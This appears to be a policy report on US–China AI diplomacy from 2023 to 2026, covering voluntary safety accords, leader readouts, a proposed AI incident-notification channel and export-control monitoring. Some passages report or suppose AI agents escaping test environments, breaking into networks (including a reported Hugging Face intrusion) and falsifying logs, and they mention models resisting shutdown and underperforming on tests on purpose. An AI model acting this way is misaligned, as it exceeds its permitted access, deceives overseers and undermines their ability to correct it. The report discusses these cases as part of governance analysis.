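### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

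1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

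The third layer is new, because it brings in an outsider while models are still in training. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can choose an auditor, who reports to the company's board. Nothing in the quoted text entitles the government to a copy of the auditor's report.

A former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States for security risks, is more dismissive in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord instead says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers, and nobody can show that a company has violated a statement of belief. The accord does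 go slightly further than this, because it also says that the companies "are committed to doing this". But the quoted wording sets no deadline or penalty, and the signatories themselves leave binding rules for later.

Nvidia knows which companies bought its products, so its signature could have been useful for counting chips. But the four layers cover how models behave, and no signatory is asked to report on compute.

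### The two systems compared

| Measure | Who is covered | Stage | Authority | Binding? | May results go to a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures, 2023 | Providers of generative AI to the public | Around launch and after, with questions about earlier training | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Yes | No provision; inspectors must protect secrets |
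| China: Framework 3.0, 2026 | Developers, service providers and users | All stages, including training | TC260, a standards committee | No | No reports to share |
| US: reporting duty, 2023 to January 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; owners of very large clusters | Before and during training | The president, through the Commerce Department | Yes, until revoked | No provision; the Act protected confidential reports |
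| US: testing agreements, 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic | Before and after release | Commerce Department, by agreement | Companies join voluntarily | Britain took part in 2024; present terms unclear |
| US: Order 14409 and the August framework, 2026 | Closed models that the NSA designates | Up to 30 days before release to partners | The president; the NSA decides coverage | No | Unclear |
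| US: White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies | Training and deployment | The companies themselves | No | No provision; reports go to company boards |

China has the stronger legal powers today, but they apply to services offered to the public. The United States came closer to collecting the information a declaration would require, but then stopped. As of November 2026, neither government was known to have a routine, binding system for recording large training runs before they began.

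### What a checkable declaration would require

The first requirement is that companies report their chips and large training runs to their government, at thresholds well below whatever limit the two sides agree on. If companies report only runs above the limit, the government learns of a violation only when the violator admits it. Companies would also have to report runs before training starts, since a forbidden run could be over within a month. The United States could revive its 2023 reporting requirement with lower thresholds. China could add compute to its planned legislation and drop the exemption for models that are never released to the public.

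Each government would then need to check the reports. Sales records from chipmakers, customer records from cloud companies and electricity bills would help it find unreported sites, and domestic inspectors would have to visit some data centres. Government computing would need separate rules, because none of the measures in the table clearly covers a training run in a military or intelligence data centre. If a declaration left out such sites, they would be the obvious place to hide a training run.

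The two governments would also have to count the same things. China's framework grades risk by setting, intelligence and scale of use, while the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability. Neither government could accept the other's assessments as evidence about compute. They could agree more easily on a common unit, such as operations per run or chips per site, than on a common measure of danger, and the United States would not have to reveal its classified test.

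Finally, officials would need legal permission to hand the information over. Article 19 of the Interim Measures forbids Chinese inspectors from leaking secrets or providing them to others "unlawfully", so a treaty could make disclosure lawful. American officials would need similar authority to release trade secrets. Even with legal permission, both governments might resist for military reasons.

Both governments have done this kind of domestic work before, for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it took the United States about three years. The convention entered into force in April 1997, Congress passed the law requiring American companies to file reports and admit inspectors in October 1998, and the United States submitted its first declarations on industrial plants in 2000. If an AI agreement allowed no time to pass such laws, neither government could vouch for its first declarations.

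## The US–China statements of 2023 and 2024 and their lack of verification terms

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. Biden had ordered American companies to report large training runs two weeks earlier, but the Commerce Department had not yet begun to collect the reports, so neither government could have declared its companies' training runs to the other. The two sides dealt with AI at three meetings: in Woodside, California, in November 2023, in Geneva in May 2024 and in Lima in November 2024. Each government published its own account, or readout, of each meeting. The wording that appears in both governments' readouts is the safest guide to what they agreed.

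### Woodside, November 2023

Biden hosted Xi at a country estate in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Treasury secretary Janet Yellen and secretary of state Antony Blinken sat beside Biden, with ten others on their side of the table, according to a press pool report archived by the American Presidency Project (2023). Xi's party included foreign minister Wang Yi and Cai Qi, who runs the general office of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

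The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which both leaders endorse talks between the governments to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also reports the agreement to hold talks but does not mention risk or safety as their purpose. In that account, Xi names AI, along with climate change, as an emerging area for cooperation. The only common ground was that officials would meet, which is "dialogue" on the scale in the first section. The Carnegie Endowment called this a modest result and noted that the form and substance of the talks were unclear.

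The leaders also argued about technology. Xi said American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". Biden said the United States would keep preventing others from using advanced American technology to undermine its security.

Biden did mention verification that day, but about drugs. At his press conference, a reporter said a new fentanyl agreement would need a lot of trust and verification, and asked whether he trusted Xi. Biden answered "trust but verify", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023).

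The drugs agreement also gave American officials more to check than the AI agreement, under which they could check only whether the meeting took place. A year after the two governments set up a working group on counternarcotics, American officials said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) that China had placed 55 substances under control, shut down dozens of online platforms and stores, and arrested hundreds of people. American officials could confirm some of this themselves, since new drug regulations are public.

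### Geneva, May 2024

Before the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024, American officials said it would focus on exchanging views about technical risks rather than on "any particular deliverables" (Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024)). They also ruled out technical collaboration and said that American policies for protecting technology were not negotiable (Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024)). Ruling out collaboration probably also excluded any serious exchange of testing methods. China's agenda was broader and included global governance and "other issues of respective concern" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024)).

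The White House named the agencies on both sides:

| Delegation | Agency | Its relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White House | National security policy on technology |
| United States | Department of State | Diplomacy, including on emerging technology |
| United States | Department of Commerce | Export controls; the US AI Safety Institute |
| China | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy |
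| China | Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy |
| China | National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulation of online services and generative AI |
| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, including telecommunications |
| China | Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | The Communist Party's coordination of foreign policy |

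Tarun Chhabra, a technology director at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese readout.

China sent several agencies that promote or plan technology, which suggests that it wanted to discuss economic development and American restrictions as well as AI's dangers. Its published account fits this, since CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the two sides also discussed how to promote AI's development "from a socioeconomic perspective". The American decision to send the Commerce Department is harder to interpret, because the department was responsible for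 both safety testing and chip controls.

Neither list includes a defence ministry, an intelligence agency or the US Energy Department, whose laboratories develop equipment for verifying nuclear agreements. None of the three leaders came from an arms control office, although both foreign ministries have one. A government preparing to negotiate inspections would normally send officials from such bodies. The lists name agencies rather than individual officials, so an arms control specialist may still have attended.

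Both governments called the discussion constructive, and each then published a complaint. The Americans raised "misuse of AI, including by the PRC", without giving examples. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI. The White House readout did not mention this objection. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024).

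American officials later credited the talks with helping cooperation at the UN. In the November 2024 press call, they said "difficult but productive conversations" had helped lead each country to co-sponsor the other's resolution on AI. The General Assembly had adopted the American resolution in March, two months before the Geneva meeting, so that meeting could have helped only with the Chinese one in July. The officials may have been including earlier contacts. They did not mention a second round of talks.

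### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit in Lima. Cai Qi and Wang Yi again accompanied Xi, and national security adviser Jake Sullivan briefed reporters for the United States.

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that Biden and Xi affirmed that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version from China's foreign ministry uses the same phrase, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". Neither sentence mentions AI, though each appears in a paragraph about it. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) adds the words "instead of AI".

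The rest of the AI passage differs between the two texts in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. According to the White House, the leaders also affirmed the need to address AI's risks and improve its safety, and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's English text includes neither point. China had also left out risk and safety after Woodside, but its officials discussed AI's risks in Geneva and in their own international initiatives, so they may just have been avoiding American phrasing. The omission of military AI matters more, because it means the Chinese text covers nuclear decisions but not conventional weapons.

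Some later accounts made the pledge sound stronger. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear laboratory Sandia, said the presidents had agreed to avoid giving AI "control of nuclear weapons systems". The pledge's wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could use AI to detect incoming missiles, plan targets or route messages without breaking the pledge.

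### What would break the Lima pledge, and who could tell

The pledge is a political statement, so a breach would violate its wording but not a law. Neither government defined that wording. The clearest breach would be deploying a system that could order a nuclear launch without a human decision. This would presumably break the pledge even if the system never ordered a launch. Building an experimental version probably would not, because people would still control the real weapons.

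It is harder to judge a system in which a person formally decides but software does most of the analysis. Suppose software reports an attack, recommends a response and gives an officer 30 seconds to confirm it. The officer makes the decision but has no time to check the report. The Lima wording seems to allow this. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already set a stricter American policy, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

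Orders given in advance are another difficulty. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a crew in a bunker still had to approve the launch. If a government replaced that crew with software, it could claim that its leaders had made the decision when they switched the system on.

Evidence of a breach would have to come from inside the command system, from its software, written procedures or operators. A defector or an intercepted message might reveal a breach. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether a launch order needs a person's approval. Even a launch would prove little, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program launched it.

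Compliance would be harder to prove than a breach. Inspectors would have to confirm that every route a launch order could take requires a person to act at some point, and that no hidden route exists. They would also need to know that the software they examined was the version that would run in a war, and a later update could make their findings obsolete.

Neither government could safely allow such an inspection. To trace the routes, inspectors would have to learn where the command posts are, how they communicate, how officers authenticate an order and who takes over if the leaders die. An enemy with that knowledge could try to destroy the posts, jam the links or forge an order, so the inspection could make a surprise attack more tempting. Managed access would not help much, because the host would want to hide what the inspectors had come to see. The United States and the Soviet Union let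 inspectors count their missiles and warheads, but their treaties did not let inspectors examine the command systems.

The two governments could still have agreed to something weaker, such as publishing their policies on launch decisions or having military officers explain in general terms where a person must act. Each side would then have understood the other's policy better, though it would have had to trust that the explanation was accurate.

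### Why the statements had no verification terms

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either government proposed verification terms, and no official in them explains why there were none. The reasons below are therefore inferences, though some are much better supported than others.

The best-documented reason for the lack of verification terms is that the meetings were exploratory. Before Woodside, an American official told reporters, "We're not talking about a long list of outcomes or deliverables", according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023). Officials set similarly low expectations for Geneva. This is enough to explain the lack of terms at the first two meetings, since an agreement to talk creates nothing to inspect. It explains Lima less fully, because the leaders there endorsed a rule of conduct, after what GZERO Media's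 *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes as months of reported resistance.

The Lima pledge may also have needed no checks because it restated what each government already meant to do. There is good evidence of this for the United States, which by May 2024 had declared that only humans would decide on using nuclear weapons. The State Department was also pressing China and Russia to make the same declaration (BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024)). The evidence for China is thinner. Xi's 2023 initiative called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention nuclear weapons, and China had not endorsed the Seoul document on military AI two months before Lima. When a reporter in Lima asked whether Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan said he could not speak for its decision-making. Still, leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear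 war, and neither side would gain much by cheating.

Distrust does not explain the lack of verification terms well, although critics warned after Woodside that Beijing could not be trusted, according to The Washington Times (2023). Governments that distrust each other usually have more reason to ask for checks, as Biden's answer on fentanyl suggests. Distrust would better explain why a government refused to open its own facilities, if the other side had asked.

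China complained about American export controls at all three meetings. In Lima, Xi criticised "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Sullivan replied that the administration would continue the controls until the end of its term. The controls clearly caused friction, but these exchanges do not show that they prevented the two sides from agreeing on a verification clause. The two countries made the Lima pledge despite the dispute.

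No official in these accounts said that verification was technically impossible. Impossibility would not explain why Woodside and Geneva lacked verification terms, since neither set a limit to verify. It is a strong explanation for Lima, even without a document to support it, though secrecy would have been as large an obstacle as technical difficulty. Most likely, both governments saw the Lima pledge as a first step, expected to keep it anyway, and knew that neither would show the other its command system.

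### What American officials said the pledge was worth

Sullivan did not claim that the United States could check the pledge. Asked for more detail about the agreement, he said that "you need to start somewhere", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he had a longer-term concern that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces". On this view, the agreement has some value whether or not anyone can verify it.

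He also distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where they are, from nuclear risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation. He called the Lima statement a step in risk reduction. Such measures often work without inspectors. In 2024, for example, each country notified the other before launching an intercontinental missile. The other side can compare a launch notice with the launch, but the Lima pledge offers nothing similar to observe.

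Before the Geneva meeting, another official had similarly argued for talks, saying that "communication on critical AI risks can make the world safer". Neither argument depends on the other government keeping a particular promise, which may be why officials were so unconcerned about verification.

When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the pledge, he replied, "No, obviously not." In April 2025, Camp and Bachman wrote that the new administration had not indicated whether it would continue the AI dialogue with China. The two governments returned to the subject in the AI talks that came out of the May 2026 Beijing summit.

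## The 2025–2026 talks: incident notices and exchange of testing methods

The AI talks that Biden and Xi started had no known second round after Geneva. According to China's readout of Trump and Xi's October 2025 meeting in Busan, South Korea, Xi listed AI among promising areas for cooperation, along with fighting telecom fraud and infectious disease, but AI talks did not follow immediately. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks then planned for September 2026 as the first on AI under the Trump administration.

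By mid-November 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing models. On the scale in the first section, these plans would take both countries past "dialogue" to "exchange of testing methods" and "incident notification". As far as is publicly known, neither the exchange nor the notifications had started.

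### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, soon after Anthropic warned about the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model. The Wall Street Journal had reported on 6 May that both governments were considering an official AI dialogue, which Bessent would lead on the American side, according to Fudan University. American officials said they would explore a new channel for regular discussions.

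Bessent went further in a CNBC interview on 14 May, saying the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026)). He seems to have meant an agreed procedure rather than a binding addition to a treaty, which "protocol" can also mean in diplomacy. Neither government is known to have published such a protocol.

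A protocol of this kind would not require either country to check on the other, since both want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. But it would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which China promotes and which the American framework of August 2026 reportedly leaves unrestricted.

Bessent described a protocol led by the United States, which would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. If he is right, American interest could fade as China catches up, although a stronger Chinese AI industry would also give Washington more to worry about.

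Trump was vaguer, saying on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked which ones, he answered "standard guardrails" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*). China confirmed only that there would be talks. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, but he did not mention a protocol or best practices (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

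### New York and Washington, September 2026

The preparatory talks were in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi met Trump at the White House. Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, mainly to discuss tariffs. Afterwards Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).

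This is one of the Trump administration's clearest endorsements of openness with China about AI, and it would apply to both countries. But Bessent was describing a proposal, and he did not say what the United States would disclose. The Chinese readout has only one sentence on AI, according to which the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues" (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

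At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly guard against the misuse of AI. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late the next evening. Xinhua published China's account, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts' AI passages, which are almost the same.

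| Point | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
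| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

In 2023 and 2024 the Americans had stressed risk, while the Chinese also wanted to discuss economic development. The phrase "risks and benefits" covers both sides' concerns, and China was now willing to use the word "risks" in its account of a summit.

The two governments still disagree about what to call the technology. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so if a channel covered only "SI incidents" in that sense, there might be nothing to report yet. The White House uses the term for AI in general, so the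 difference is probably harmless, but a working agreement would have to specify which systems it covers.

The accounts give few details, and neither passage mentions testing or inspection. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. China's list also includes an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. An accident with a military AI system might fall under either that memorandum or the arrangement for incident notices.

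Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. A shared inspectorate would probably conflict with these positions, but a telephone line between two governments does not, since it needs no international body.

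### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. For a notice to reach Beijing in time to be useful, the company has to detect the break-in and report it to Washington, and American officials have to decide it is serious enough to pass on. They then send the notice, and Beijing replies. So far the two governments have publicly agreed only that there will be a channel.

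A developer may not know what its agents have done. In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so a government relying on OpenAI for notice would have learned of the attack from Hugging Face first.

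Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules only partly do this. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but they report to a state office, not the federal government. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. These rules seem to be written for operators whose own networks are harmed, so they may not cover a developer whose AI agent has damaged a network abroad.

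The threshold in the American proposal in September was an incident that could affect national security, which could mean almost anything. Triolo expects that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. The hospital break-in would meet Triolo's threshold, but would meet Chan's only if it disrupted the hospital's work. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

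A low threshold for reporting incidents would produce many notices, each revealing something about a company's failures, and officials might stop taking them seriously. A high threshold would exclude the near misses from which engineers learn the most. The governments also have to decide whether to report accidents that stay within one country. If a Chinese laboratory's model resisted being shut down but harmed nobody, American researchers would want to know, but China would have little reason to tell them.

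An incident notice needs someone to write it and someone with authority to read it. Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. Neither government has said who would handle the notices on its side.

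Above all, the notice would have to convince Beijing that the break-in was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. American officials could send the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, but these might expose the company's training methods or a software flaw that American intelligence agencies wanted to keep secret. Chinese officials would also have reason to doubt the record, since agents have falsified logs before.

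Beijing could acknowledge the notice, ask questions, share the hospital's own records or ignore it, since having a channel does not oblige either side to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI agreement could set a deadline for replying and require a minimum of technical detail, but there is no sign yet that this one will.

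### Why a notice cannot reveal what the sender conceals

The sender chooses what a notice contains. If no notice arrives, there may have been no incident, the company may have missed or hidden one, or officials may have decided that an incident fell below the threshold or deliberately withheld the notice. The receiving government cannot tell which of these happened from the lack of a notice alone.

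Some simple arithmetic shows how little silence proves. Let p be the chance that a serious incident happens in a given year, and r the chance that the other government reports it if it does. After a year without a notice, and assuming no false alarms, the chance that an incident took place is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Suppose p is 0.5. Before a notice is sent, the company must detect the incident and report it, and the government must judge it serious and pass it on. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, r is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 0.41. A year without a notice then lowers the estimated chance of an incident only from 50% to 37%. If the government has decided to hide every incident, r is zero and the estimate stays at 50%. These numbers are invented, but in general silence is reassuring only when the receiver already trusts the sender's reporting.

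The nuclear industry has the same problem. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Governments then negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which both the United States and China have joined. Other countries can check a host's reports against fallout that crosses the border, but an AI accident inside a laboratory leaves no such trace.

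The channel is therefore most trustworthy for incidents that do damage in the receiving country. China could compare the American account with the hospital's records, and the United States would have a strong motive to be honest, because China might otherwise mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. Even then, a government that had attacked deliberately could use the channel to claim it was an accident.

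Incident notices would do almost nothing to verify a limit on training, because a rule about incidents would not require anyone to report a forbidden training run that went well. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, made a more modest case for the dialogue, telling a panel that it could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. He also thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their relationship.

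### Bessent's November speech and the exchange of testing methods

Bessent added testing to the American agenda on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US–China Relations. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and practices for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. The Treasury prepared and released the speech's text, so it is better evidence of American policy than his television interviews.

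In May he had described American practices that the rest of the world would adopt, but now he spoke of an exchange. He wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), though he was talking about relations in general and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The offer also went beyond the Biden administration's position before the Geneva talks, when officials ruled out technical collaboration.

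No Chinese official is known to have confirmed this part of the plan. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's article on the speech, mentions the dialogue but not the testing or the alert channel. The omission may not be significant, since the article was a short piece about a gala dinner. China had already backed sharing testing practices in the 2024 Shanghai Declaration, so an objection in principle would be surprising.

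A testing practice is a method, such as a way to isolate an agent during a test or a rule for when to advise against release. A government can share one without sharing a model or even a test score. The table compares an exchange of practices with three closer forms of cooperation that are easy to confuse with it.

| Arrangement | What the governments share | What each learns about the other's closed models |
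|---|---|---|
| Exchange of practices | Test designs, procedures and criteria | Nothing directly |
| Joint exercise | Scores on a model that anyone can download | Nothing, though each sees how competent the other's testers are |
| Exchange of results | Scores that each reports for its own models | What the other side claims |
| Testing each other's models | Access to the models | How the models behave under the visitor's own tests |

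Bessent's remarks cover only the first row. The United States and its allies went further in 2024, but neither the United States nor China is known to have offered the other anything similar.

Even an exchange of testing practices has limits. Testers usually keep their exact questions private because a developer who knows them can train a model to pass. A detailed test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons could itself help someone build one. The American benchmark for hacking ability is classified, and officials would be reluctant to describe it to the country they most suspect of cyberattacks. The two sides would probably begin by exchanging general procedures.

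Models that deliberately do badly when they detect a test might be a good early subject for an exchange of testing methods. China's cybersecurity standards committee raised this problem in September, and American developers face it too. Explaining how to catch such a model reveals little about any particular system, although a dishonest developer could use this knowledge to hide a model's abilities better. Sharing methods would not show whether either country tests its models before release.

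### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China had objected. Xi still called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

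According to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping both considered safeguards positive, "at least on a minimal basis". When a reporter asked what that meant, Trump replied that they had not discussed definitions. Russian president Vladimir Putin, who also met them in Shenzhen, said that all three broadly agreed on the need to watch some uses of AI for security threats.

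Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump was more definite, saying that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He also joked that super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that there were no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. "Joint" suggests that the same rules would bind both countries, but each might be left to enforce them on its own companies. In the same appearance Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

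Neither government is known to have announced a formal session of the new dialogue by late November. The "next exchange" both had promised may have been the presidents' conversation, or officials may have met without publicity. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, most of the experts who spoke to VOA thought that a first exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices would be enough to show that both sides were serious. By that standard, the meeting was at best inconclusive, since neither government has said that they exchanged any such information.

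### Human involvement in military decisions

The most specific result attributed to Shenzhen concerns military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff (2026).

The only evidence of the agreement is the account of Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was speaking on a subject the Pentagon handles. VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In Xinhua's version, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention military decisions. China may have agreed privately and seen no need to say so publicly, or Bessent may have read too much into a general remark.

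On the day of the meeting, the United States, China and Russia issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's summary of the declaration does not mention AI. Since the three governments could agree on a security text in Shenzhen, the lack of one on military AI probably means that the understanding was informal or that somebody did not want it written down.

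If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers much more than the 2024 Lima statement, which applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also cover conventional weapons and perhaps cyberattacks. But its wording is looser, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. The second half of Bessent's sentence is stricter, but it applies only to "major" actions, a term he did not define.

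Depending on how these words are interpreted, both countries could satisfy them without changing anything. The US Army's Patriot air defence batteries have long had an automatic mode, in which the system can fire unless a soldier stops it. An American official could say that soldiers are involved because they supervise the battery. A Chinese official could say the same about a swarm of attack drones that an officer had launched and could recall.

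Militaries also face pressure to keep human involvement brief. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

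## Export controls and end-use checks: the US preference for monitoring on its own terms

US export controls forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. Apart from intelligence, they are one of the US government's main sources of information on how many AI chips Chinese companies have. The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in 2026 would not provide that information. Under the controls, American officials can question Chinese buyers, limit what they do with the chips and sometimes visit them. China has no similar rights over data centres in the United States, so this monitoring is unilateral, even when Chinese officials agree to a visit.

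### How a chip licence works as a monitoring tool

A company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to China applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license. BIS and other agencies consider the product, the buyer and the intended use, and may attach conditions to an approval. Until January 2026, their default was to refuse licenses for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which computes about as fast as the H100 in the earlier examples but has more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips.

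To qualify for this review, the exporter must give BIS:

- the number of the same chips it has shipped to American customers, and the chip's speed, memory and power use;
- a description of the buyer's physical security and of how the buyer screens its own customers;
- a list of customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, who will use the chips remotely;
- confirmation that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons work.

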